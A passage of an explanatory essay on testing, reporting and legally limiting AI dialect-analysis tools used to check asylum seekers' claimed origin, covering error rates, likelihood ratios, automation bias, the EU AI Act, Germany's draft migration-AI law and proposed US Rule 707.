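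Counting abstentions can also make a model's error rate look too low. In an extreme example from PCAST, a method tested 1,000 times gives 990 inconclusive results and ten false matches. Its false positive rate looks like 1%, although every definite answer is wrong. If the dialect model answers for only 40 of 100 Syrians and gets eight of those 40 wrong, the testers should tell the agency that 20% of the answers were wrong and that the model gave no answer for 60 people. But they should count everyone when calculating a likelihood ratio, because the model may answer at different rates for Syrians and Egyptians.

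The agency should repeat the test whenever the company changes the model, its training data or its threshold, and whenever the agency changes its telephones. It should compare the old and new versions speaker by speaker, because average accuracy can rise while results for one group get worse. Suppose the old version makes 15 errors on 100 speakers, and the new version corrects ten of them but makes eight new ones. Accuracy rises from 85% to 87%, but all eight new errors could be on Yemenis, which may be what happened when the BAMF retrained DIAS. The agency should also replace some of the test speakers each time, or the company may gradually tune the model to the test.

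### What the standards require

Existing standards support most of this procedure but don't require an asylum agency to follow it. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code covers the investigation of crime in England and Wales. Even there, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code* not to reject evidence merely because it breaches the code. A breach will often affect the weight of the evidence rather than whether the court hears it.

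The international standard is less demanding about validation. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), part 4 of ISO 21043, applies to opinions from both human judgement and statistical models. It requires laboratories to use methods suited to their purpose, but only recommends that they support those methods with validation studies. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, explain how a laboratory can conform to ISO 21043 while also meeting a stricter standard that includes calibration and validation under casework conditions.

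The Regulator requires validation and wants experts to take regular tests with known answers, if possible without knowing that they are being tested. For cases where such tests aren't feasible, the Regulator ranks four substitutes by the assurance they give, with review by a colleague last. The Upper Tribunal relied on that kind of review as one of the main safeguards when it accepted Sprakab's anonymous reports.

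PCAST is the strictest. It requires error rates from several independent studies and argues that without them, a similarity between two samples has no value as evidence. The Regulator lets experts estimate probabilities from experience if they say so and warn that other experts may disagree. For a dialect with few speakers, nobody may ever run a proper test, and a frank opinion may be better than none. But that does not justify relying on untested opinions about speech from Damascus or Cairo, where testers could easily find enough speakers.

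AI researchers have lately paid more attention to construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and offers a checklist for people who design benchmarks for language models. The main risk it describes is that a benchmark's task may be only weakly linked to the ability it supposedly measures, which would make a high score irrelevant or misleading. A dialect model, for example, could score well by recognising the recording equipment or the places people mention. Testers could check for this by having Egyptians talk about the streets of Damascus, and by recording native speakers of two dialects in both. If the model is responding to dialect, its answer should change when the speaker switches dialect and stay the same when only the topic changes.

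### Numbers or words

The standards disagree most about how to state a conclusion. The Regulator prefers a calculated likelihood ratio when the data are good enough. When data are limited, the expert should give a range, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", and a phrase from a fixed scale. When the expert has only experience to rely on, they should use only the phrase, and nobody should convert it into a number.

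European forensic institutes recommend that experts always choose a number first, even a subjective one, and then look up the matching phrase, which is meant to make them think about both hypotheses. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) cites criticism of such numbers when they haven't been calibrated or validated. In one study it cites, handwriting experts estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average.

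PCAST describes a different approach, in which the examiner declares a match or no match and reports how often such declarations are wrong. Morrison and colleagues object that this discards information near the threshold. If the dialect model named a region only at 70% or above, it would name one at 71% but not at 69%, although the evidence would be almost identical.

There is also a case against reporting a single ratio. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that a likelihood ratio is personal, because it depends on the expert's choices, and that the theory behind the odds rule doesn't justify using one person's ratio in another person's reasoning. The paper doesn't reject likelihood ratios, but it recommends that experts show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable choices. That seems right for origin analysis, where the ratio can change greatly depending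 on whether the comparison group includes imitators or people who moved.

Reporting the strength of evidence in words doesn't avoid these problems. "Much more probable" means a ratio of 100 to 1,000 on the Regulator's scale, but 1,000 to 10,000 on a scale that Morrison and colleagues adapted from the European guideline. Experts may also choose words that are too strong. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that most examiners chose "strong support" for one pair of faces whose calculated ratio was about 27. The paper puts the European range for that phrase at 10,000 to 1,000,000, and Morrison and colleagues' version starts at 1,000, so 27 is far too low on either scale. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* suggests that firearms examiners may overstate their evidence in the same way.

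A model can produce a number for every recording, and a proper test can show whether those numbers are trustworthy. The company should therefore report a tested ratio with its range and an accompanying phrase.

### How people read the conclusions

People tend to give the conclusion less weight than they should, whatever form it takes. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people understand likelihood ratios. In nine of them, researchers divided each person's odds after the evidence by their odds before it, which gives the ratio the person had in effect used. They then compared this with the ratio the expert had stated. When the expert stated a ratio of one million, the median ratio people used was often below ten.

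People may also respond less to the number than to whether it seems big. Morrison and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450, and that people treat all ratios on the same side of it much alike. They propose this as a hypothesis to test, since most of the studies used only two ratios.

Readers can mistake weak evidence for one side as evidence for the other. In one experiment, 64% of people who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to one side took it as support for the other side. The share was 32% when people saw the whole verbal scale and 13% when they read a number instead. An asylum official who reads that the evidence slightly favours an applicant could count it against her.

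Readers given a numerical likelihood ratio may commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to mistake the ratio for the odds that a hypothesis is true. Suppose the model's result is 27 times as probable for an Egyptian as for a Syrian. An official who commits the fallacy will think the odds that the woman is Egyptian are 27 to one, a probability of 96%. If one in ten such claims came from Egyptians and the rest were truthful, the correct probability would be 75%.

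Explaining what a likelihood ratio means seems to help people very little. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert testifying about a voice comparison. Among people with unambiguous answers, 3% of those who heard an explanation updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 0.7% of those who didn't. In these groups, 13% and 17% respectively committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which the researchers did not consider evidence of an improvement.

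Some of the apparent misunderstanding may be reasonable distrust. In Thompson and Newman (2015), *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, people gave the same ratio less weight when it came from shoeprints than from DNA. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, 897 mock jurors were more sceptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints. A person who doubts a method should discount its result, and these experiments can't always distinguish this discounting from confusion.

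Professionals do not clearly do better. *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals* (2020) tested 269 people, including judges, prosecutors and detectives, on fingerprint reports. They answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly and generally overestimated their understanding. *The Interpretation of Forensic Conclusions by Professionals and Students* (2023) later compared professionals with 96 students and found no significant difference between the groups. However, Rassin's *Likelihood ratios in psychological expert opinion, and their reception by professional judges* found that 79 Dutch judges had a satisfactory understanding of a psychologist's opinion stated as a likelihood ratio.

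There is no good evidence yet that any one format is best. Numbers reduce the weak-evidence mistake, and verbal statements may reduce the prosecutor's fallacy. The Regulator's recommended wording, that the observations are "more probable" under one proposition than the other, may be better than either, but none of the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed tested such wording. None of these experiments used asylum officials. An agency should therefore test its report form on its own staff by asking them what a result means and what they would do next.

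### When the result comes first

Even someone who understands a result may trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias when the result comes from a machine. The closest evidence here concerns trust in institutions. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, de Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2026) gave 133 criminal justice professionals one sound and one unsound expert report. On average, the professionals couldn't tell the two apart, and those who missed the flaws were less critical of reports from well-known institutions. A result from a government's own software might also get less scrutiny, although the experiment didn't test that.

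An earlier conclusion can also change how a person sees the evidence. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint to an American in Oregon with "100 percent certainty". A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, confirmed it. The match was wrong, and the man spent two weeks in detention. A review committee mainly blamed confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for existing beliefs. According to PCAST, the first examiner had treated unclear details as similarities and explained away the differences.

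One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but the risk is serious enough that the Regulator considers a colleague's review more valuable when the reviewer doesn't know the first opinion. At the BAMF, by contrast, the official reads the DIAS result before the asylum interview.

It doesn't follow that the official should always see the result last. People who have already made up their minds may ignore a correct warning. The agency could find out which order works better with case files whose true answers it knows. It would randomly assign officials to one of three conditions:

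- They judge the file without any result from the model.
- They see the result first and then judge the file.
- They record a judgement, see the result and may then change their minds.

Some of the model results shown to officials should be deliberately wrong. If officials accept 80% of truthful claims without the model but only 70% after seeing a false alarm, the false alarms have led them to reject an additional one in ten truthful claims. The agency would need about 290 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether recording a judgement first protects applicants from false alarms, and whether it also makes officials miss more false claims.

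### A sample report

The report below concerns the woman who says she grew up in Homs and never lived in Egypt. All its figures are invented.

- Result: Version 3.2 of the model classified the recording as Egyptian Arabic. It could also have chosen four other regions, "none of these" or "no answer".
- Strength: The model gives this result about 27 times as often for people who grew up in Egypt and speak naturally as for people who grew up in Syria, away from its southern border, and never lived in Egypt. For Egyptians who imitate a Syrian accent, the ratio is about 12. Allowing for the size of the test, it could be anywhere from 5 to 59. In words, the result is "more probable" if the speaker grew up in Egypt, the third of five steps on a scale that runs from "no more probable" to "very much more probable".
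- If the history is different: For a Syrian who spent at least two childhood years in Egypt, the ratio is between 1 and 3. The result would then give little or no help in choosing between the two accounts.
- Tested conditions: A university with no stake in the model tested this version on 540 people from Syria and Egypt who were not in its training data. School records showed where they grew up. Each spoke for two minutes on the same type of office telephone.
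- Errors by group: The table gives the number of people in each group whom the model classified as Egyptian. For the three Syrian groups, these are errors.

| Group | Speakers | Classified as Egyptian | 95% interval | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, away from the southern border | 200 | 6 (3%) | 1% to 6% | 20 |
| Syria, near the southern border | 60 | 6 (10%) | 5% to 20% | 8 |
| Syria, with two or more childhood years in Egypt | 40 | 10 (25%) | 14% to 40% | 10 |
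| Egypt, speaking naturally | 200 | 160 (80%) | 74% to 85% | 20 |
| Egypt, imitating a Syrian | 40 | 14 (35%) | 22% to 50% | 6 |

- What the result does not show: It does not show the speaker's nationality, whether she is lying, or how likely it is that she grew up in Egypt. That likelihood also depends on the other evidence in her case. The test did not include people who learned Arabic as a second language or grew up in refugee camps, so the error rates may not apply to them. An official may use the result to decide whether to order a full expert analysis, but not as a reason to refuse the claim.

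## Legal and practical limits on use

An agency could promise to use a model's result only as a reason to order a full expert analysis, as in the sample report, and drop the promise a year later. An applicant can rely on such a limit only if it has legal force. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly meets this need, but it sets no minimum accuracy, and its main duties for asylum tools don't apply until December 2027.

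### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, making them lawful only under certain conditions. Several of its rules apply only to systems that use biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. A recording that software analyses for dialect seems to fit this definition, but the content of someone's Reddit posts doesn't.

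| What the system infers | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, from biometric data | Banned, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for law enforcement |
| Emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| The risk that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned |
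| Other sensitive or protected traits, or emotions in other settings, from biometric data | High-risk |
| Lying, when police or migration authorities use polygraphs "or similar tools" | High-risk |
| Whether someone qualifies for asylum, including how reliable the evidence is, when the system assists the authorities | High-risk |

The Act's banned inferences include race but not language, nationality or ethnic origin. Its preamble lists language among the categories into which biometric systems may sort people. DIAS is therefore probably a biometric categorisation system, but a lawful one unless sorting people by dialect amounts to inferring their race. That would be hard to argue for Gulf and Levantine Arabic, but easier for a system that identified speakers of Hazaragi, because most of them belong to one ethnic group, the Hazaras.

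The EU AI Act treats lie detectors differently depending on who uses them. A company that ran voice stress analysis on its own staff would probably break the ban on inferring emotions at work. An asylum agency could run the same software on applicants if national law allowed it and the system met the Act's high-risk requirements. The programs in the Oklahoma jail study did about as well as chance, so their makers would struggle to show adequate accuracy, but the Act doesn't rule them out in advance.

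The high-risk duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. They include the following:

- Accuracy: The provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions.
- Data: The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the place and setting in which the deployer will use the system.
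- Documentation: The provider must write a technical file, and the system must log events automatically. Both parties must keep their logs for at least six months.
- Oversight: The people supervising the system must understand its limits, know about automation bias and be able to disregard a result.
- Use by public bodies: An authority must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and tell people that it is using the system on them. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think it poses a risk.

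The data requirement would make it hard to defend testing Yemenis with software that has no model of Yemeni Arabic. But for systems that help examine asylum claims, the provider checks its own compliance. An agency that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, so it would write the accuracy statement and also be its main reader. Asylum systems are also listed in a non-public part of the EU's register.

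The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a preparatory task, but it never exempts profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of an individual's personal aspects. The BAMF calls a DIAS result one indication among several, which could support a claim to the exemption. That claim ought to fail because DIAS evaluates where a particular person probably comes from, and officials use the result to judge that person's account. No court has decided the point, and Verfassungsblog reported in June 2026 that no cases about DIAS were pending.

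The bans in the table have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including asylum tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using, unless they changed the design significantly. DIAS might therefore not have to comply before then.

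The amendments also allow deployers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary, so an agency could use data on ethnicity to check whether its software misjudges Kurds more often than Arabs. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support this.

### Germany's draft law

Germany wants to use much more AI in asylum, visa and residence cases. DIAS already has a legal basis in section 16 of the Asylum Act. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a draft law that the interior ministry completed on 25 June 2026, would add three broader powers:

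- Development: Authorities could use personal data from their case files to train, validate and test automated systems, if the systems serve their work and the data are necessary. This includes sensitive data, such as religion, with safeguards.
- Monitoring: They could search completed cases for general patterns. They would have to leave out biometric data unless separating it took unreasonable technical effort.
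- Internet matching: They could automatically compare an applicant's data with public information from the internet. This would require reasoned doubts about a statement that matters to the decision, and the comparison would have to be necessary to resolve them. A person would always have to assess the result and, where appropriate, verify it.

For all three powers, authorities would have to prevent discriminatory algorithms from developing or being used. But the operative text doesn't define discrimination, set an accuracy threshold or require error rates. An authority that didn't know its false alarm rate for each group could hardly tell whether it was obeying the law. For example, the BAMF might never notice if DIAS results wrongly contradicted Syrians from border areas three times as often as other Syrians.

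The power to test systems on real case data may be the most useful part of the draft. It would give the BAMF a clear legal basis for comparing old recordings with passports that turned up later. But the draft permits such tests without requiring them. The ministry also puts the cost to the administration at zero, which is hard to believe if staff are to test systems properly and check every internet match by hand.

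Training on past cases is riskier. Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, quote the government's explanation that a system should learn when to decide on an asylum application and how to check the evidence. But past decisions aren't ground truth. If officials rejected truthful applicants because of faulty dialect results, a model trained on those decisions would learn to repeat the mistake. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reports that experts at a parliamentary hearing gave a similar warning about past errors.

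Monitoring could also introduce new inferences about origin. Köver and Biselli report that the government wants to use it to find out, among other things, whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region. The June draft sensibly forbids using the results to assess the characteristics of individuals, but an official who has read that a surname is typical of Egypt can't easily forget it when an applicant with that surname claims to be Syrian.

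Internet matching requires someone to make a claim about identity by deciding whether an account belongs to the applicant. These matches become much less reliable when many applicants have no account to find. The draft requires a human check but doesn't set a required level of certainty. It also doesn't define reasoned doubt, so officials might treat a DIAS mismatch, which is itself uncertain, as sufficient grounds for a search that produces another uncertain inference.

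Authorities would also have to document each match and its result, but delete the internet data as soon as they no longer needed it. Deletion protects privacy, but if it happened before an appeal, an applicant matched to a stranger's account could no longer show the court why the account wasn't theirs. Authorities should keep the data until the time for appeals has run out.

The ministry argues that applications are rising, offices lack staff and decisions are inconsistent. It says that officials would remain fully responsible for every decision, and that software would only point out things such as contradictory or unusual statements. *Lieber schlecht als recht* (Priebe and Känner, 2026) accepts that the staff shortage is real, but argues that the bill fails to provide the legal certainty and data protection it promises. *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* (Reuter,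 2026) reports that dozens of organisations have warned against the plans and that experts criticise the lack of requirements for evaluation and transparency.

The bill is not yet law. The cabinet approved a version in late July 2026, and the parliamentary committee on the interior held its hearing on 23 November, according to the Bundestag's *Anhörung zum KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz* (2026). Parliament was still debating it on 26 November.

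### Evidence rules in the United States

US federal courts can exclude expert testimony based on an unreliable method. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert has used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

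It is less clear what happens when a party presents a program's output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and doesn't know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such output.

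The version of May 2026 would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low rate of error. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. A draft note suggests what judges should consider, including:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
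- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand"
- which records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system

These questions resemble the test that specialists in voice comparison agreed on in 2021. The note advises courts to exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, but it accepts that validation studies can overcome this problem. That seems right, because an analyst's explanation can also sound convincing and be wrong.

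The rule may never take effect. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association calls it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. They do when an expert testifies, but this objection doesn't address witnesses who only ran the software. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that people already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

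In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts in the autumn instead of seeking public comment on the revised version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

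Even if it were adopted, Rule 707 would do little for asylum seekers, because the Federal Rules of Evidence don't bind US immigration courts.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies also limit what their customers may infer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. They also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as migration and law enforcement without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibited most emotion recognition, and it prohibited using biometric data to infer much the same traits that the AI Act's ban covers.

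AI companies' usage policies can be stricter than the law, and they apply outside Europe. But an asylum seeker is not a party to the contract between the company and its customer, and may not know which model an official used. A company that receives a few paragraphs of text and a question about the writer's first language can't easily tell whether the customer is a teacher or an immigration officer. Anyone can also run an open model, such as Llama, on their own computer, where its developer can't see how they use it.

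A model that refuses to infer hidden attributes protects people without their having to complain. GPT-4o's audio models, for example, declined to classify speakers. But refusals are inconsistent, and GPT-4 readily guessed the traits of Reddit users. A company can also change its policy or model at any time, so applicants need protection that doesn't depend on either.

### Ban, validate or treat as a lead

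Some people who want to limit these inferences would ban them in high-stakes decisions. Others would allow them after validation for the exact use, and still others would allow them only as a lead for further inquiry. A truthful woman from Yemen would be treated differently under each approach if DIAS reported her speech as "other dialect".

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education. Lawmakers gave two reasons in the preamble. They doubted that such systems were reliable across cultures and situations, and they pointed to the power that employers and schools have over the people they assess. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to asylum interviews, which the ban does not cover.

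Under a ban, the woman would have no result to rebut, but a truthful applicant without papers would lose a possible source of support, such as a favourable report from a company like Sprakab. A ban on formal analysis also wouldn't stop an official or interpreter from drawing conclusions from the woman's accent, and she would find an unrecorded impression harder to challenge than a written report.

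PCAST and the voice-comparison specialists would allow a method once tests under the conditions of the case had shown that it works well enough. On this view, the authority has to show that its test covered people like the speaker before the result counts. She could defeat the DIAS result by pointing out that the system had no model for Yemeni Arabic, which is a much fairer burden than having to prove where she grew up.

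Requiring validation also has drawbacks. Speakers of rare language varieties might never have a validated test to support a true claim. A validated method would still make errors. If it wrongly contradicted 3% of truthful applicants, those applicants might find it harder to persuade an official who knew the method had been validated.

The BAMF and the IND want to use quick results only as leads. Applicants can answer a mismatch at the interview, but this may be hard for them, since they would seldom have taken the test if they could easily prove their origin. Verfassungsblog notes that applicants may object to the result and offer other evidence, but can't find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result influenced the decision.

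A lead is fair only if further inquiry can clear the person. In the earlier calculation for DIAS, 225 of 1,000 applicants had unsupported claims, and 134 of those 225 were telling the truth. Suppose all 225 received a full expert analysis that contradicted 90% of false claims and 5% of truthful ones, with errors independent of the software's. It would contradict 82 false claims and 7 truthful ones, so the share of truthful people among those with an adverse result would fall from 60% to about 8%.

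The Home Office paid roughly £252 for each report. At that price, the second analysis would cost about £57 per applicant, averaged over all 1,000, which is slightly more than the DIAS test itself. At the prices Hoskin and colleagues consider realistic, it would cost £158 to £315 per applicant. The benefit would be smaller if the software and the expert tended to misjudge the same people, such as speakers from border regions. Even so, an agency can't credibly describe the first result as only a lead if it can't afford the second analysis.

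A ban on lie detection in asylum interviews seems right until someone shows that a system works there. A truthful person cannot prove that she wasn't lying, and the tests so far do little to justify putting her in that position. For systems that infer a speaker's origin, it would be better to require validation before a result can count against anyone. An unvalidated result could still prompt a full analysis, but it should not go into the file that the deciding official reads.

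### Protections for the applicant

Many authorities say that they don't refuse anyone because of language analysis alone. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because an official can nearly always cite some other doubt, however slight, as in KY's case. A stricter rule would require the official to write down what the decision would be without the language result. If the official would otherwise accept the claim, the authority should not refuse it, because the language result would be deciding the case.

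An applicant needs the recording to challenge a result, as the Supreme Court recognised in MN and KY. If software produced the result, she also needs the model version, every probability the software reported, the rule used to turn those probabilities into a verdict, and the error rates for people with a similar background. The version matters because retraining can change the result for the same recording.

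The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But the rules that define high-risk systems are among those the EU postponed. An explanation that software classified someone's speech as Gulf Arabic would also be of little use without the software's error rates.

An asylum seeker also needs a right to a counter-analysis. Running the same recording through the same model will normally give the same answer, so the second analysis should use a different method, preferably a qualified expert and a new interview. The authority should pay for it, because few asylum seekers can, and should wait for the report before deciding. The counter-expert should be required to consider a rival origin and to use the same scale of conclusions as the first analyst, so that the official can compare the two reports.

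One applicant's lawyer can't test a whole system. An independent laboratory could test it for everyone if the authority gave it access to the model, as the draft note to Rule 707 suggests. Applicants could then cite the laboratory's results instead of each commissioning a study.

The BAMF should log every recording attempt, including discarded ones, along with the model version, the full result, the official's verdict and any later proof of origin. These logs would reveal selective repetition of recordings and anomalies at particular offices, such as Heidelberg. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because an appeal can take years. The BAMF should keep the logs and old model versions for as long as it keeps the recordings.

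Finally, the authority should decide in advance when it will stop using a system. Suppose the BAMF had agreed to pause DIAS for any nationality if at least four of the next six reports failed to support the claim. At the 2021 support rate for Yemenis, 91.3%, the chance of a pause would have been less than one in 1,000. At the early 2022 rate, 27.8%, it would have been about 78%.

Such a rule would sometimes pause a system that was correctly detecting false claims. The disruption would be modest, because the authority could send applicants to human experts while it ran old recordings through both versions of the model. If the new version turned out to have caused the problem, the authority should reopen the refusals that relied on it without waiting for applicants to ask, since few of them would know that anything had gone wrong.
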